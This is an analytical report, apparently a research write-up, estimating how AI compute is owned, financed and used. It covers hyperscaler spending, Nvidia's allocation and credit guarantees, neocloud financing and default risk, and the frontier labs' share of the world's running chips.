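Capital spending gives some idea of what *f* might be in 2027, since it pays for both Nvidia's chips and the companies' own. Kress said the five largest hyperscalers were expected to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. The 2026 figure is fairly secure. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) reported that the five had spent $330 billion in the first half and that analysts expected another $469 billion in the second. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected $770 billion by extending the trend since GPT-4's release.

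Estimates for 2027 vary more. Epoch AI projected just over $1 trillion, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reported a Bank of America estimate of $1.16 trillion. The analysts' past revisions suggest the lower figures may prove too low. Mint reported that they had raised their 2027 forecasts for the five by an average of 183%, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. They had raised their forecast for Alphabet, Google's parent company, from $82 billion to $301 billion.

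But money is getting tighter. Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to spend about $163 billion more than they take in during 2027. The five sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German article for investors, reports that Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over twelve months and that Meta's quarterly investment exceeded its operating cash flow for the first time. Amazon still plans to spend significantly more in 2027 than the roughly $220 billion it budgeted for 2026.

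Other buyers are also spending amounts that only the largest companies used to spend. The same article puts SpaceX's 2026 investment at about $86 billion, close to Oracle's $92.5 billion for the fiscal year ending May 2027. CoreWeave plans to spend $38 billion and Nebius $27 billion. SpaceX's total includes rockets and satellites, just as Amazon's includes warehouses, so none of these figures directly measures spending on chips.

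Nvidia's own forecast is a more useful comparison. In August, Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow by about 70% in the fiscal year that runs to January 2028, and it raised that forecast in November, according to Tom's Hardware. At the August growth rate, if the five increase their spending by 63%, from $800 billion to $1.3 trillion, and give Nvidia the same portion of it, their share of Nvidia's revenue would fall from 50% to 48%. If they spend only the $1.16 trillion that Bank of America expects, it would fall to 43%. Both shares would be lower under Nvidia's November forecast if the five spent the same amounts. A switch to in-house chips would also reduce their share of Nvidia's revenue, but it would increase their share of all new compute.

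### Who gets the scarce chips

Nvidia may not be able to make enough chips for everyone, in which case who owns them will depend on which buyers it supplies first as well as on how much each can spend. In August, its customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100% in the next fiscal year, but Nvidia had secured supplies for only about 70% and expected shortages to last at least until the end of that year. Its higher forecast in November suggests that it has since found more supply.

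Nvidia has a commercial interest in helping buyers outside the five. Google and Amazon design competing chips, while Kress said customers beyond the hyperscalers have "no interest in designing their own custom silicon." Nvidia expects these customers to provide roughly half of its data center business, and it helps finance some of them. In August it said about a quarter of its business in the following year would come from AI labs whose purchases it expected to support with its own balance sheet. Nvidia (2026) also announced partnerships with six investment firms, including Apollo and BlackRock, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, subject to final agreements.

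This support could fail when credit becomes scarce. Tunguz notes that buyers outside the hyperscalers have weaker balance sheets and smaller cash flows. Libnanews reports that Nvidia has conditional agreements worth up to $32 billion with companies that rent out computing power, and that some of these agreements could shrink or disappear if the companies can't finance the equipment. Kress said Nvidia could redeploy its hardware to other customers if necessary. In a credit squeeze, the five would be among the few customers able to buy that hardware, so their share of purchases would probably rise.

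Memory is another constraint. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware, and multiyear memory contracts accounted for most of the latest increase. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need similar memory. If Nvidia has reserved enough of it, Google and Amazon may not be able to increase production as fast as they would like.

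Power takes even longer to arrange. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in August that companies often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead, so the sites they already hold will largely determine who can install chips in 2028. Nvidia has reserved a site in Ohio for its own hardware, with an initial 4.25 gigawatts for OpenAI to use. OpenAI would otherwise have to compete with the hyperscalers for a site or rent from one of them.

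Forecasts about who will get scarce chips can go wrong within months. In August, Nvidia expected ACIE to drive most of its growth in the October quarter, and hyperscale growth to pick up again only the following quarter, when more Vera Rubin chips would be available. But in the October quarter, hyperscale revenue grew by $11.4 billion and ACIE revenue by $7.2 billion.

### Three paths to the end of 2028

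The table shows where the five's share could be at the end of 2028 under three sets of assumptions. All three start from the estimated 66% at the end of 2026 and assume that the world adds 50 million H100e in 2027 and 70 million in 2028, bringing the stock from 50 million to 170 million. The rise in annual additions from 30 million in 2026 to 50 million in 2027 is close to the 70% revenue growth that Nvidia forecast in August, before it raised its outlook. The 2028 figure is a guess.

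| Assumptions for 2027 and 2028 | Wider spread | 2026 pattern continues | Renewed concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house chips' share of new compute | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Portion of in-house chips sold to others | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Five's share of all other new chips | 45% | 52% | 61% |
| Five's share of all new compute (*f*) | 52% | 62% | 75% |
| **Five's share of stock, end of 2028** | **56%** | **63%** | **72%** |

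The wider-spread path assumes that the five raise their spending only as much as Bank of America expects, that memory shortages limit the supply of their own chips, and that Google sells more TPUs to labs. For concentration to resume, their share of Nvidia's chips would have to return to its October 2025 level while Google and Amazon made many more chips for their own use. This could happen if neoclouds and labs could no longer borrow but the five still could. Even then, the five's overall share would end only about one percentage point above its level at the end of 2025.

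The pace of growth has little effect on the results. Halving the additions in both years would change them by about two points at most. The uncertainty about the starting share has even less effect, because most of the chips that will be in use at the end of 2028 don't exist yet. If the five held 66% at the end of 2025 instead of 71%, each result would be less than one point lower.

The result depends mainly on *f*, which depends most on who buys the chips that Nvidia and other vendors sell. If everything else follows the 2026 pattern, raising the five's share of those chips from 45% to 61% raises the result from 59% to 67%. Varying the in-house portion of new compute between 20% and 40% gives results from 61% to 67%. Doubling outside sales of in-house chips to 20% lowers the result by about two percentage points.

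The five would have far more compute than they have now even if their share fell. On the wider-spread path, their holdings grow from about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 95 million at the end of 2028. Everyone else's grow from about 6 million to 75 million, nearly four times the world's stock at the end of 2025.

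## Do neoclouds spread control, or rent it back to the same few companies?

Neoclouds spread the ownership and operation of AI chips much more than their use. At CoreWeave, by far the largest neocloud, two customers provided 65% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The biggest known contracts at other neoclouds are with Microsoft, Meta and other companies that already own or rent a lot of compute. Neoclouds still have some say in who uses their chips because they choose their customers, but they can refuse a small customer far more easily than one whose payments cover their loans.

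### How a neocloud pays for its chips

A neocloud usually finds a customer before it buys the chips. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Nitin Agrawal said a typical contract lasts five years. The large ones are "take or pay", meaning the customer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. CoreWeave incurs most of the cost at the start, when it buys the hardware, and covers it with loans, customer prepayments and its own capital.

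The loans are for particular clusters and are secured by the chips and the customer contracts. CoreWeave's own credit rating is below investment grade, but this collateral has reduced its borrowing costs, according to Mint's *Why this American stock skyrocketed 25% but plunged 6% later* (2026). Agrawal said the customer's payments pay off the debt on a cluster within the first contract. CoreWeave can then rent out the chips again with no loan against them.

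This way of borrowing favors large customers. A lender that relies on five years of payments would rather have them from Microsoft than from a startup that may not last that long. Committed contracts provided 98% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, so it rents out very little by the hour. In the summer it closed its first loan facility designed for shorter contracts, which should make smaller customers easier to finance, but the facility is only $2.6 billion, and CoreWeave has about $47 billion of debt.

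The model works best if old chips keep their value. Agrawal said CoreWeave had recently rented out A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, on a contract that runs into 2029. Gulf News (2026) reports that rents for CoreWeave's older chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter. But these prices come from a severe shortage, and only a small part of the fleet is up for renewal, because most of CoreWeave's chips have not reached the end of a first contract.

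CoreWeave leases some of its data center space from developers whose operations it doesn't direct, and it holds only 20% of a joint venture that is building a campus in New Jersey. At such sites, the landlord, the chip owner and the tenant are separate parties.

### CoreWeave's size and debts

Epoch AI estimates CoreWeave's compute from its electricity use. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power. The chips it had added that year used about 1,470 watts each, including their share of the servers and networking. Epoch AI estimated that a B200 uses about 2,080 watts and the newer B300 about 2,260, and used these figures to convert the power CoreWeave added in 2025 into chips. Hardware that CoreWeave had bought but not yet switched on brought the total to about 852,000 H100e, or 4% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

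CoreWeave had 850 MW of active power at that point and more than 1.7 gigawatts (GW) by September 2026, as CoreWeave (2026) reported in its third-quarter results. It expects to finish the year with more than 1.85 GW. Suppose that it fills the extra gigawatt with B300s and that each counts as about two and a half H100s, like a B200. Adding them to the 0.78 million H100e already running at the end of 2025 gives:

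0.78 million + (1 GW ÷ 2,260 watts) × 2.5 ≈ 1.9 million H100e

If the world's stock reaches 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, CoreWeave will have more than doubled in size, but its share will be just under 4%, no larger than before.

CoreWeave has contracted for a total of 4.6 GW of power, but contracted power can take years to become operating capacity. The 360 MW it has secured in Indonesia, for example, won't start to come online until about early 2028. For comparison, S&P Global (2025) reported that Amazon's cloud division had added 3.8 GW in twelve months, though that figure covers all computing, not just AI.

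Debt has paid for much of this growth. CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September, according to CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026). It earned $207 million from operations in the third quarter and paid $846 million in net interest. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, argues that its backlog more than covers the debt. The backlog is revenue that customers have committed to but CoreWeave hasn't yet earned, and at $132.5 billion it is 2.8 times the debt. But that is revenue before costs, and CoreWeave still has to buy the chips for part of it. In June, CoreWeave had begun deliveries on contracts that made up only a little over half of the backlog.

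Short seller Jim Chanos puts CoreWeave's pre-tax return on invested capital at 2% to 3%, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). CoreWeave's bonds due in 2030 were yielding about 15% in November, so if Chanos is right, borrowing at that rate to expand would lose a lot of money. Agrawal has ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields. However, CoreWeave's operating margin has been improving, and it raised its prices by about 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, though it needs those prices to last until it has paid for the chips.

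### The rest of the sector

CoreWeave is too large to represent the typical neocloud. It has cited an outside estimate that it was larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. In August, Intrator said CoreWeave had added close to 500 MW of power in the second quarter, more than any other neocloud operated in total. Both comparisons come from CoreWeave, which has a reason to look dominant, but Epoch AI's cursory review also found no rival close to it in scale.

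A recent industry study counted 323 neoclouds, according to ot.gr's *Microsoft* (2026). Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia compute it can't assign to a named owner. If so, neoclouds including CoreWeave owned at least about 12% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Many of those chips would have to belong to small firms or to companies in Asia, because the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe together have less compute than CoreWeave.

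The table shows the large customers that companies and news reports have named. The power limit for the smaller companies is Intrator's.

| Neocloud | Operating power | Large customers | What is known of the contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Over 1.7 GW | Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Meta up to $14.2 billion; OpenAI up to $22.4 billion by late 2025, since expanded |
| Nscale | Under 0.5 GW | Microsoft, Anthropic | $103 billion in total, about 42% of it from Microsoft |
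| Nebius | Under 0.5 GW | Microsoft, Meta | Its chief executive calls this business temporary |
| IREN | Under 0.5 GW | Microsoft | Texas capacity due to start in early 2027 |
| Lambda | Under 0.5 GW | Microsoft | Among the suppliers Microsoft is reviewing |

Microsoft appears in every row. Microsoft executive Mat McBride said in June that demand was so strong that the company had to borrow GPUs from competitors, according to UDN's *微軟砸數百億美元捧紅新雲端 如今退出部分建案 轉向擴建自家資料中心*, a Taiwanese account of a Bloomberg investigation.

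### How much capacity the big tenants use

CoreWeave's quarterly filings list every customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, without naming them. CoreWeave (2026) reported that Customer A accounted for 45% of first-quarter revenue and Customer B for 20%. A year earlier, one customer provided 72% and no other reached 10%. Customer A is probably Microsoft, the sector's most important early customer, although CoreWeave warns that the letters can refer to different companies in different filings.

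CoreWeave has become less dependent on one customer, largely by adding other very large customers. According to *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025), its largest customer's share of the backlog fell from about 85% to about 35% in the first nine months of 2025. Over the same period, CoreWeave (2025) announced the Meta contract, a larger commitment from OpenAI and a sixth contract with an unnamed "leading hyperscaler". If OpenAI accounted for the full 35% of the $55.6 billion backlog and Meta's contract were counted at its maximum value, the two companies would have made up about 60% of the backlog.

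CoreWeave has many smaller customers, including the trading firm Jane Street, the design company Canva and the equipment maker Caterpillar. It also sells managed inference, which means running AI models for customers who don't want to rent whole clusters. Annualized revenue from this service grew from $1 million to more than $100 million within months of its launch, and CoreWeave expects at least $250 million by the end of 2026. That would be just over 1% of the $20 billion or more in annualized revenue it expects overall.

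These figures allow a rough estimate of how much neocloud capacity serves five tenants: Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Assume that CoreWeave has half the capacity of the larger neoclouds, that revenue is a fair guide to capacity, and that Customers A and B are both among the five. The low case gives the other neoclouds the 42% that Microsoft alone provides at Nscale:

0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 42% ≈ 54%

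The high case assumes that the five use 85% of CoreWeave's capacity and 80% of everyone else's, which gives about 83%. The range is therefore about half to four-fifths. The small firms in the rest of the sector may well have more varied customers, which would lower the figure for all neoclouds.

If neoclouds own 12% of the world's compute, these five tenants use roughly 6 to 10 of those percentage points, and everyone else uses the remaining 2 to 6. Neoclouds have given smaller customers more access to compute, but much less than the neoclouds' share of the chips suggests.

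### Microsoft's retreat

Microsoft is cutting its list of neocloud suppliers and concentrating on its own data centers, though it hasn't decided which suppliers to drop. Delays are a large part of the reason. Microsoft pulled out of Nscale's main British site after grid connection problems pushed the site's power supply into the 2030s (Mehraj, *Microsoft tightens oversight of neocloud data center projects, Bloomberg News reports*). It also dropped a preliminary plan to rent 1.35 GW from Nscale in West Virginia and won't use an option to expand in Texas. It still has contracts with Nscale in Portugal and Norway (Nayar, *Microsoft Reportedly Steps Back From Renewing Data Center Contract With Nvidia-Backed Nscale*).

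The effect on control depends on who takes the capacity. If Microsoft moves the work to its own data centers, the user stays the same, but a hyperscaler owns and operates the compute instead of a neocloud. In Texas, control spread slightly when Figure AI, a robotics company, took some of the capacity that Nscale might otherwise have rented to Microsoft. But Anthropic and Google have been buying more from neoclouds, so much of the rest could pass from one large tenant to another.

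Arkady Volozh, who runs Nebius, expects its dependence on a few large customers to be temporary. He told investors in March that Nebius uses contracts with companies such as Microsoft and Meta to grow, knowing that they will eventually stop outsourcing. On this view, those customers are paying for an independent cloud that will later serve a wider market. But Gartner, a research firm, estimates that 80% of neoclouds could merge or close by the end of 2030.

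### What a separate operator can refuse

Even when a hyperscaler or lab rents the chips, the neocloud's staff run the site and its managers choose the tenant. OpenAI benefited from this after Microsoft, which had been its main cloud provider, agreed in January 2025 to let it use others at times. CoreWeave then signed OpenAI directly, which annoyed many Microsoft executives. Without a large independent operator in the market, OpenAI would have had fewer alternatives to Microsoft.

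A neocloud also loses little by refusing a customer when chips are scarce. Interfax's *Bloomberg сообщил о снижении активности Microsoft в сфере дата-центров* reported that when Microsoft declined to take more capacity in early 2025, Intrator said CoreWeave had found another buyer. By August 2026, Agrawal said several customers were competing for every GPU that came online. In November, Intrator said CoreWeave could sell all of its capacity to waiting buyers but was choosing to hold some back.

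CoreWeave can also intervene after it has signed a customer. It sells the software that assigns jobs to machines and monitors them, so it should often be able to stop one customer's work without cutting power to a building. A tenant that rents an entire cluster may run more of its own software, in which case CoreWeave would see less and have less precise ways to intervene.

The contracts limit how freely a neocloud can use these powers. CoreWeave can turn away a new applicant, but it has promised existing tenants years of service. About a quarter of its contracted revenue in March 2026 was for work more than four years away. If it shut out a customer that provided 45% of its revenue, it would put at risk the income that secures its loans. Dropping a trading firm or a startup would have little effect on it. A neocloud therefore has more control over access for customers with little compute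 than for those with the most.

Large tenants also influence the operator. Microsoft has sent employees to sites run by Nebius, Nscale and IREN to check that the buildings meet its specifications and the law. IREN delivered capacity in Texas in August, then delayed its start to January or February 2027. IREN says the delay is due to network changes Microsoft asked for. People familiar with the project told Bloomberg there were problems with the cabling. IREN won't face penalties for delays caused by Microsoft's requested changes.

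Apart from any legally required checks, neoclouds choose customers for commercial reasons. Agrawal listed CoreWeave's priorities as strategic importance, new customers, deeper existing relationships and good returns. None of these concerns what a customer might do with the chips. A second operator is another company a dangerous user would have to get past, but it also gives a user refused by one provider another place to apply.

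### Nvidia's hold on the neoclouds

Unlike Google and Amazon, neoclouds have no chips of their own design to fall back on. Intrator describes CoreWeave's product as "NVIDIA infrastructure delivered through our cloud." Nvidia has also invested in CoreWeave and Nscale, and has taken stakes in or formed partnerships with dozens of other AI companies. Capacity reports a further $6.3 billion arrangement between Nvidia and CoreWeave to expand GPU infrastructure. Intrator expects customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of CoreWeave's spending in 2027.

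Nvidia also guarantees some of its partners' obligations. When a lender or landlord considers a neocloud too risky, Nvidia can promise to cover payments the neocloud can't make. The neocloud gets its financing and Nvidia sells more chips. Asianet Newsable reports that Nvidia had $118 billion in total guarantees in October 2026 and $32 billion in commitments to neoclouds, down from $36 billion a quarter earlier.

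It isn't clear whether the $32 billion for neoclouds is part of the $118 billion in guarantees. If it is, neoclouds account for about 27% of the guarantees, and most of the rest presumably supports AI labs and data center developers. If the commitments are separate, Nvidia's combined exposure could be as high as $150 billion. The $118 billion is therefore a poor measure of how much Nvidia has committed to neoclouds.

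Kress, now also Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the credit backstops take effect only if a partner can build and deliver the computing infrastructure. They protect against a shortage of tenants or money once a site is running. Much of the trouble in 2026 has come earlier, from late grid connections, faulty cabling and missing permits, which the backstops don't appear to cover.

Nvidia influences which neoclouds can grow, because it allocates scarce hardware and can make a weak borrower acceptable to lenders. Unlike an operator, it doesn't decide which jobs run on their chips. Hundreds of companies may own and operate the hardware, but many would struggle to expand if Nvidia withdrew its support. Colette Kress, Nvidia's CFO, said in November that the company was "rigorously evaluating" future investments and guarantees.

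### What happens if a neocloud defaults

No large neocloud appears to have defaulted so far, but investors took the possibility seriously in the autumn of 2026. CNA's *CoreWeave beats quarterly revenue estimates as AI demand defies growing doubts* reported in November that five-year credit default swaps on CoreWeave, a form of insurance against default, were trading at 1,135 points, or about 11.35% of the insured amount per year. A standard approximation turns that price into a yearly default rate:

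yearly default rate ≈ price of insurance ÷ (1 − share of the debt that lenders recover)

If lenders recover 40%, the implied default rate is about 19% a year, and the chance of a default within five years is about 61%. These figures overstate the risk investors expected, because the price includes compensation for bearing that risk. The price also predates CoreWeave's third-quarter results, which sent its shares up 25% the next day. Still, the price implies that default was a realistic prospect for the sector's strongest company.

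If a neocloud failed, lenders to a particular cluster would have a claim on its chips and on the customer's payments. They would have good reason to keep the cluster running, because the customer owes money only if the service is available. A cluster with power, cooling and a paying customer is also worth more than its GPUs would be if sold used. The most likely outcome is therefore that the site gets a new owner or operator and keeps its customer. A customer that had paid in advance could still lose money, because secured lenders are normally repaid first.

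A disorderly default would be worse. The neocloud might lose the staff who run the cluster, or a landlord might lock the building over unpaid rent while lenders argued about who owned the chips. The tenant would have to move its work elsewhere at short notice, which is hard when providers are sold out. Tenants sharing a cluster would be more exposed than a tenant renting a whole site, because each would have less reason to rescue the cluster.

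If a neocloud's chips were sold during a credit crisis, the buyer could well be the company already renting them. Microsoft or Meta would know the site and still need the capacity. If either bought the chips, the same company would still use them, but their owner, and possibly their operator, would again be one of the five largest holders.

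## How much of the world's AI compute do the frontier labs use?

Five American frontier labs had access to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, a little under 40% of the AI compute then running. That share is probably growing, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Both still rent nearly all their compute, but Anthropic has ordered chips of its own and OpenAI is leasing an entire campus.

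Ownership and use of compute can move in opposite directions. If ten new neoclouds each buy 100,000 chips and rent them all to OpenAI, ownership spreads while use becomes more concentrated. The reverse happens if Google installs a million TPUs and rents them out to thousands of startups and universities. The labs' share of use could therefore have gone up or down while the five largest owners' share rose from 63% to 71%.

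### Estimates for five labs

Epoch AI published estimates of compute use in May 2026, and fuller, less tentative ones in September. The September estimates cover research, training and inference, and count all the chips a lab has available, including idle ones.

| Lab | H100e, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
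| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data center power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into a number of chips by dividing it by what each type of server draws. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. The main uncertainty is whether 1.9 GW covers only the computing equipment or the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that it covers the whole facility. As a check, Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e, which is very close to the power-based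 estimate.

Anthropic hasn't published a comparable power figure, so Epoch AI relies on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI had an interest in understating Anthropic's capacity, but estimates of Amazon's data centers offer some support for the figure. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic held Trainium2 chips equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. However, Anthropic reportedly spent only about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, while the memo says it had almost three-quarters as much power. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap.

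SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to estimate, since most of it was in two well-documented data centers near Memphis. The documentation lists 635,000 H100e instead of 615,000, apparently because the model includes the possibility that part of an expansion had started before the end of the year.

Google and Meta are the hardest, because an outsider has to estimate how many chips they own, how many were running and how many of those went to the lab. For DeepMind, the calculation is:

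4.98 million owned × 69% running × (50% × 35% + 50% × 57%) ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The expression in brackets is DeepMind's share of Google's compute. Google's finance chief said about half of that compute went to Google Cloud, which includes Gemini models sold to businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the half Google used internally, for 46% overall. The true share could plausibly be between a third and two-thirds.

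Outside its frontier lab, Meta uses its AI chips mainly to recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI assumes that Meta Superintelligence Labs got just over half of the company's running chips, but calls this a rough judgment and allows for a range of 33% to 80%. OpenAI has the highest median estimate, but DeepMind may well have had more compute.

### The labs' share of the world total

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, about 31% of the 20 million that vendors had sold by the end of 2025. But some of those chips were still in transit or waiting to be installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter article by Josh You, estimates that about 16 million H100e were running if chips take one quarter to install. On that basis, the labs' share was 38%.

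With a two-quarter delay, only about 12 million chips would have been running, and the labs' 6.1 million would be 51% of them. But a longer delay also means fewer working chips for DeepMind and Meta. Accounting for that lowers the labs' total to about 5.6 million and their share to 47%, so the conclusion that they used less than half still holds, but narrowly.

The uncertainty in the individual estimates matters about as much. If their errors were independent, the total would probably fall between 5.2 million and 7.5 million H100e, or 33% to 47% of 16 million. But some of the errors are shared, so the real range is wider.

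The total also includes both serving customers and research and development, which includes training. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between the two. If the other labs did the same, all five together used less than a fifth of the world's running compute to develop new models.

The total leaves out some closely related uses. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI thinks this may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI excludes this compute because OpenAI neither pays for it nor controls it. Anthropic does pay when cloud companies serve its models, so the estimate for Anthropic includes those chips. The total also excludes Microsoft's and Amazon's own model developers, as well as the Chinese labs, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) doesn't yet cover.

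Counting labs instead of whole companies makes use look more dispersed than it is. On the same assumptions, Google used about 0.7 million H100e internally outside DeepMind, and Meta used about 0.8 million outside its lab. Including these raises the five companies' share from 38% to 48%.

Who supplies the chips matters to anyone who wants to stop a lab, because a separate company could in principle refuse to supply it. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 2.9 million of the 6.1 million H100e, and nearly all of that came from separate companies. The other three labs mainly used their own companies' chips.

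### Can the labs keep growing faster than the world?

You argued in May 2026 that the two independent labs would soon take a much larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Anthropic's revenue was growing even faster than OpenAI's had, which would help it pay for more computing power. Eventually, though, the labs' computing power can't grow faster than chip production, because too few chips will be left outside the labs.

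He illustrates this with two labs that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share after *t* years is:

20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

The labs' share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 84% after five, so his figure of roughly 80% is right. But the labs would have to buy nearly all the compute that chipmakers produced in the fifth year. If the world's stock at the start of a year is 1 and the labs hold a share *s* of it, they must add 3*s* to quadruple their compute, while the world adds 2. They therefore need 1.5 × *s* of all new compute, which comes to 95% in the fifth year. In the sixth it would be 126%, which they could reach only by taking over chips that others already had.

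Google, Meta, governments and Chinese companies are unlikely to leave nearly all new chips to the labs. If they and other users kept half, the labs could keep quadrupling their compute only until their share reached a third, which would take less than two years. You acknowledges that long contracts tie up much of the existing compute, but his illustration doesn't account for this. The slowdown he predicts could therefore arrive well before the labs use most of the world's compute.

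The result also depends heavily on a small difference between two uncertain growth rates. If the labs' compute grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, their share would take four and a half years to double.

To keep quadrupling their compute each year after reaching the limit, the labs would need total production to quadruple each year too. You says this would require spending to more than double every year. But he assumes from past trends that a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, and at that rate spending would have to triple. In 2025, new compute grew 2.7-fold while the largest companies' capital spending rose 70%, so each dollar bought nearly 60% more compute. Even at that rate, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $6 trillion in 2029, or about 6% of today's world output.

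### What has happened in 2026

The labs have been spending more on compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 total. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025. Two sites, SpaceX's Colossus 1 and Amazon's Indiana campus, added about 480,000 H100e to Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, a 40% increase from December.

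But compute may have grown less than spending, because rental prices have risen. Google's agreement with SpaceX works out at about $4.50 per H100e-hour if the 110,000 GPUs are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for multiyear contracts in August 2025. OpenAI buys most of its compute on long contracts, so the increase probably affects it less than it affects a company that needs chips within weeks.

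The world's supply of AI compute also seems to be growing nearly as fast as You expected. The world added about 13 million H100e in 2025, and Nvidia reported in November that its data center revenue had risen 110% in a year. If spending on new compute grew as fast as that revenue and each dollar bought 30% more compute, the world would add about 36 million H100e in 2026. The stock would then reach 56 million, which is 2.8 times its level a year before and somewhat above the 50 million assumed earlier for the owners' shares.

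Outside forecasts cited by You put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. If Blackwell chips supplied the extra power, the two labs would together have around 11 million H100e, or 25% to 28% of the compute likely to be running, up from 18% a year earlier. That rise would be slightly faster than his illustration implies, but the estimate rests on forecasts made before the labs had installed most of the chips.

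The chip shortage supports the idea that production will limit the labs. Colette Kress said on Nvidia's August call that a lack of compute, rather than technology or customer demand, was holding back the labs' growth. Nvidia's other customers were also short of chips, so the labs were already competing for supply while using less than half of the world's compute.

### OpenAI's campus and Anthropic's chips

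Kress put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 GW of Nvidia hardware. A year earlier, Nvidia had announced a partnership with OpenAI for at least 10 GW. The 12 GW is six times the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and much of it is years away. When OpenAI gets capacity from Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave, the cloud company normally operates the chips and either owns them or leases them from someone else.

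OpenAI has a more direct role in the Ohio campus. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will lease nine buildings with about 4.25 GW of capacity to OpenAI for 20 years. The first building is due to enter service in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028. SB Energy would own the site, and OpenAI would presumably operate the computers itself or hire a contractor. The leases don't determine who will own the chips, which could be OpenAI or a company set up by outside investors.

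Nvidia will have influence there too, because, with some exceptions, the buildings can house only its hardware. That would leave little room for the chip OpenAI is designing. In return, Nvidia guarantees the leases. Its exposure grows as each building opens, to a maximum of $105 billion, and then shrinks as OpenAI pays the rent.

This campus accounts for 89% of Nvidia's $118 billion in guarantees. Guarantees for everyone else total $13 billion, so most of the company's $32 billion in commitments to neoclouds must be separate from these guarantees. Nvidia had paid nothing on any of its guarantees by November.

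Other labs may get similar help. Nvidia plans to support the credit of an unnamed lab for nearly 2 GW of compute. But Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) reports that Nvidia will now focus its help on land, power and buildings. A lab could lease a campus with Nvidia's backing but still need to find financing for the chips.

Anthropic is taking a different approach by buying TPUs outright. Its $21 billion order, roughly estimated at 1.4 million H100e, would exceed all the compute it used at the end of 2025. Anthropic would own these chips but could pay another company to house and operate them. Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic* also mentions an infrastructure investment with Fluidstack, a neocloud. Most of Anthropic's other new capacity is rented. In April it agreed to large expansions with Amazon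 and Google. The Amazon deal includes a target of 1 GW of Trainium chips in 2026, which Amazon would own and operate.

If Anthropic owned and operated its TPUs, no cloud company could cut off its access to them by closing its account. A government that wanted to stop a workload would have to order Anthropic to stop it or cut the power to the site.

### SpaceX rents to its competitors

In May 2026 SpaceX leased Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of power, according to CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal*. Anthropic also gets part of Colossus 2 and pays $1.25 billion a month for the two. SpaceX remains the owner and operator.

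Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company had moved its own training to Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a less flattering explanation for the rental from Bloomberg's reporting: SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Those problems would matter less to a tenant that didn't need to link the site to others.

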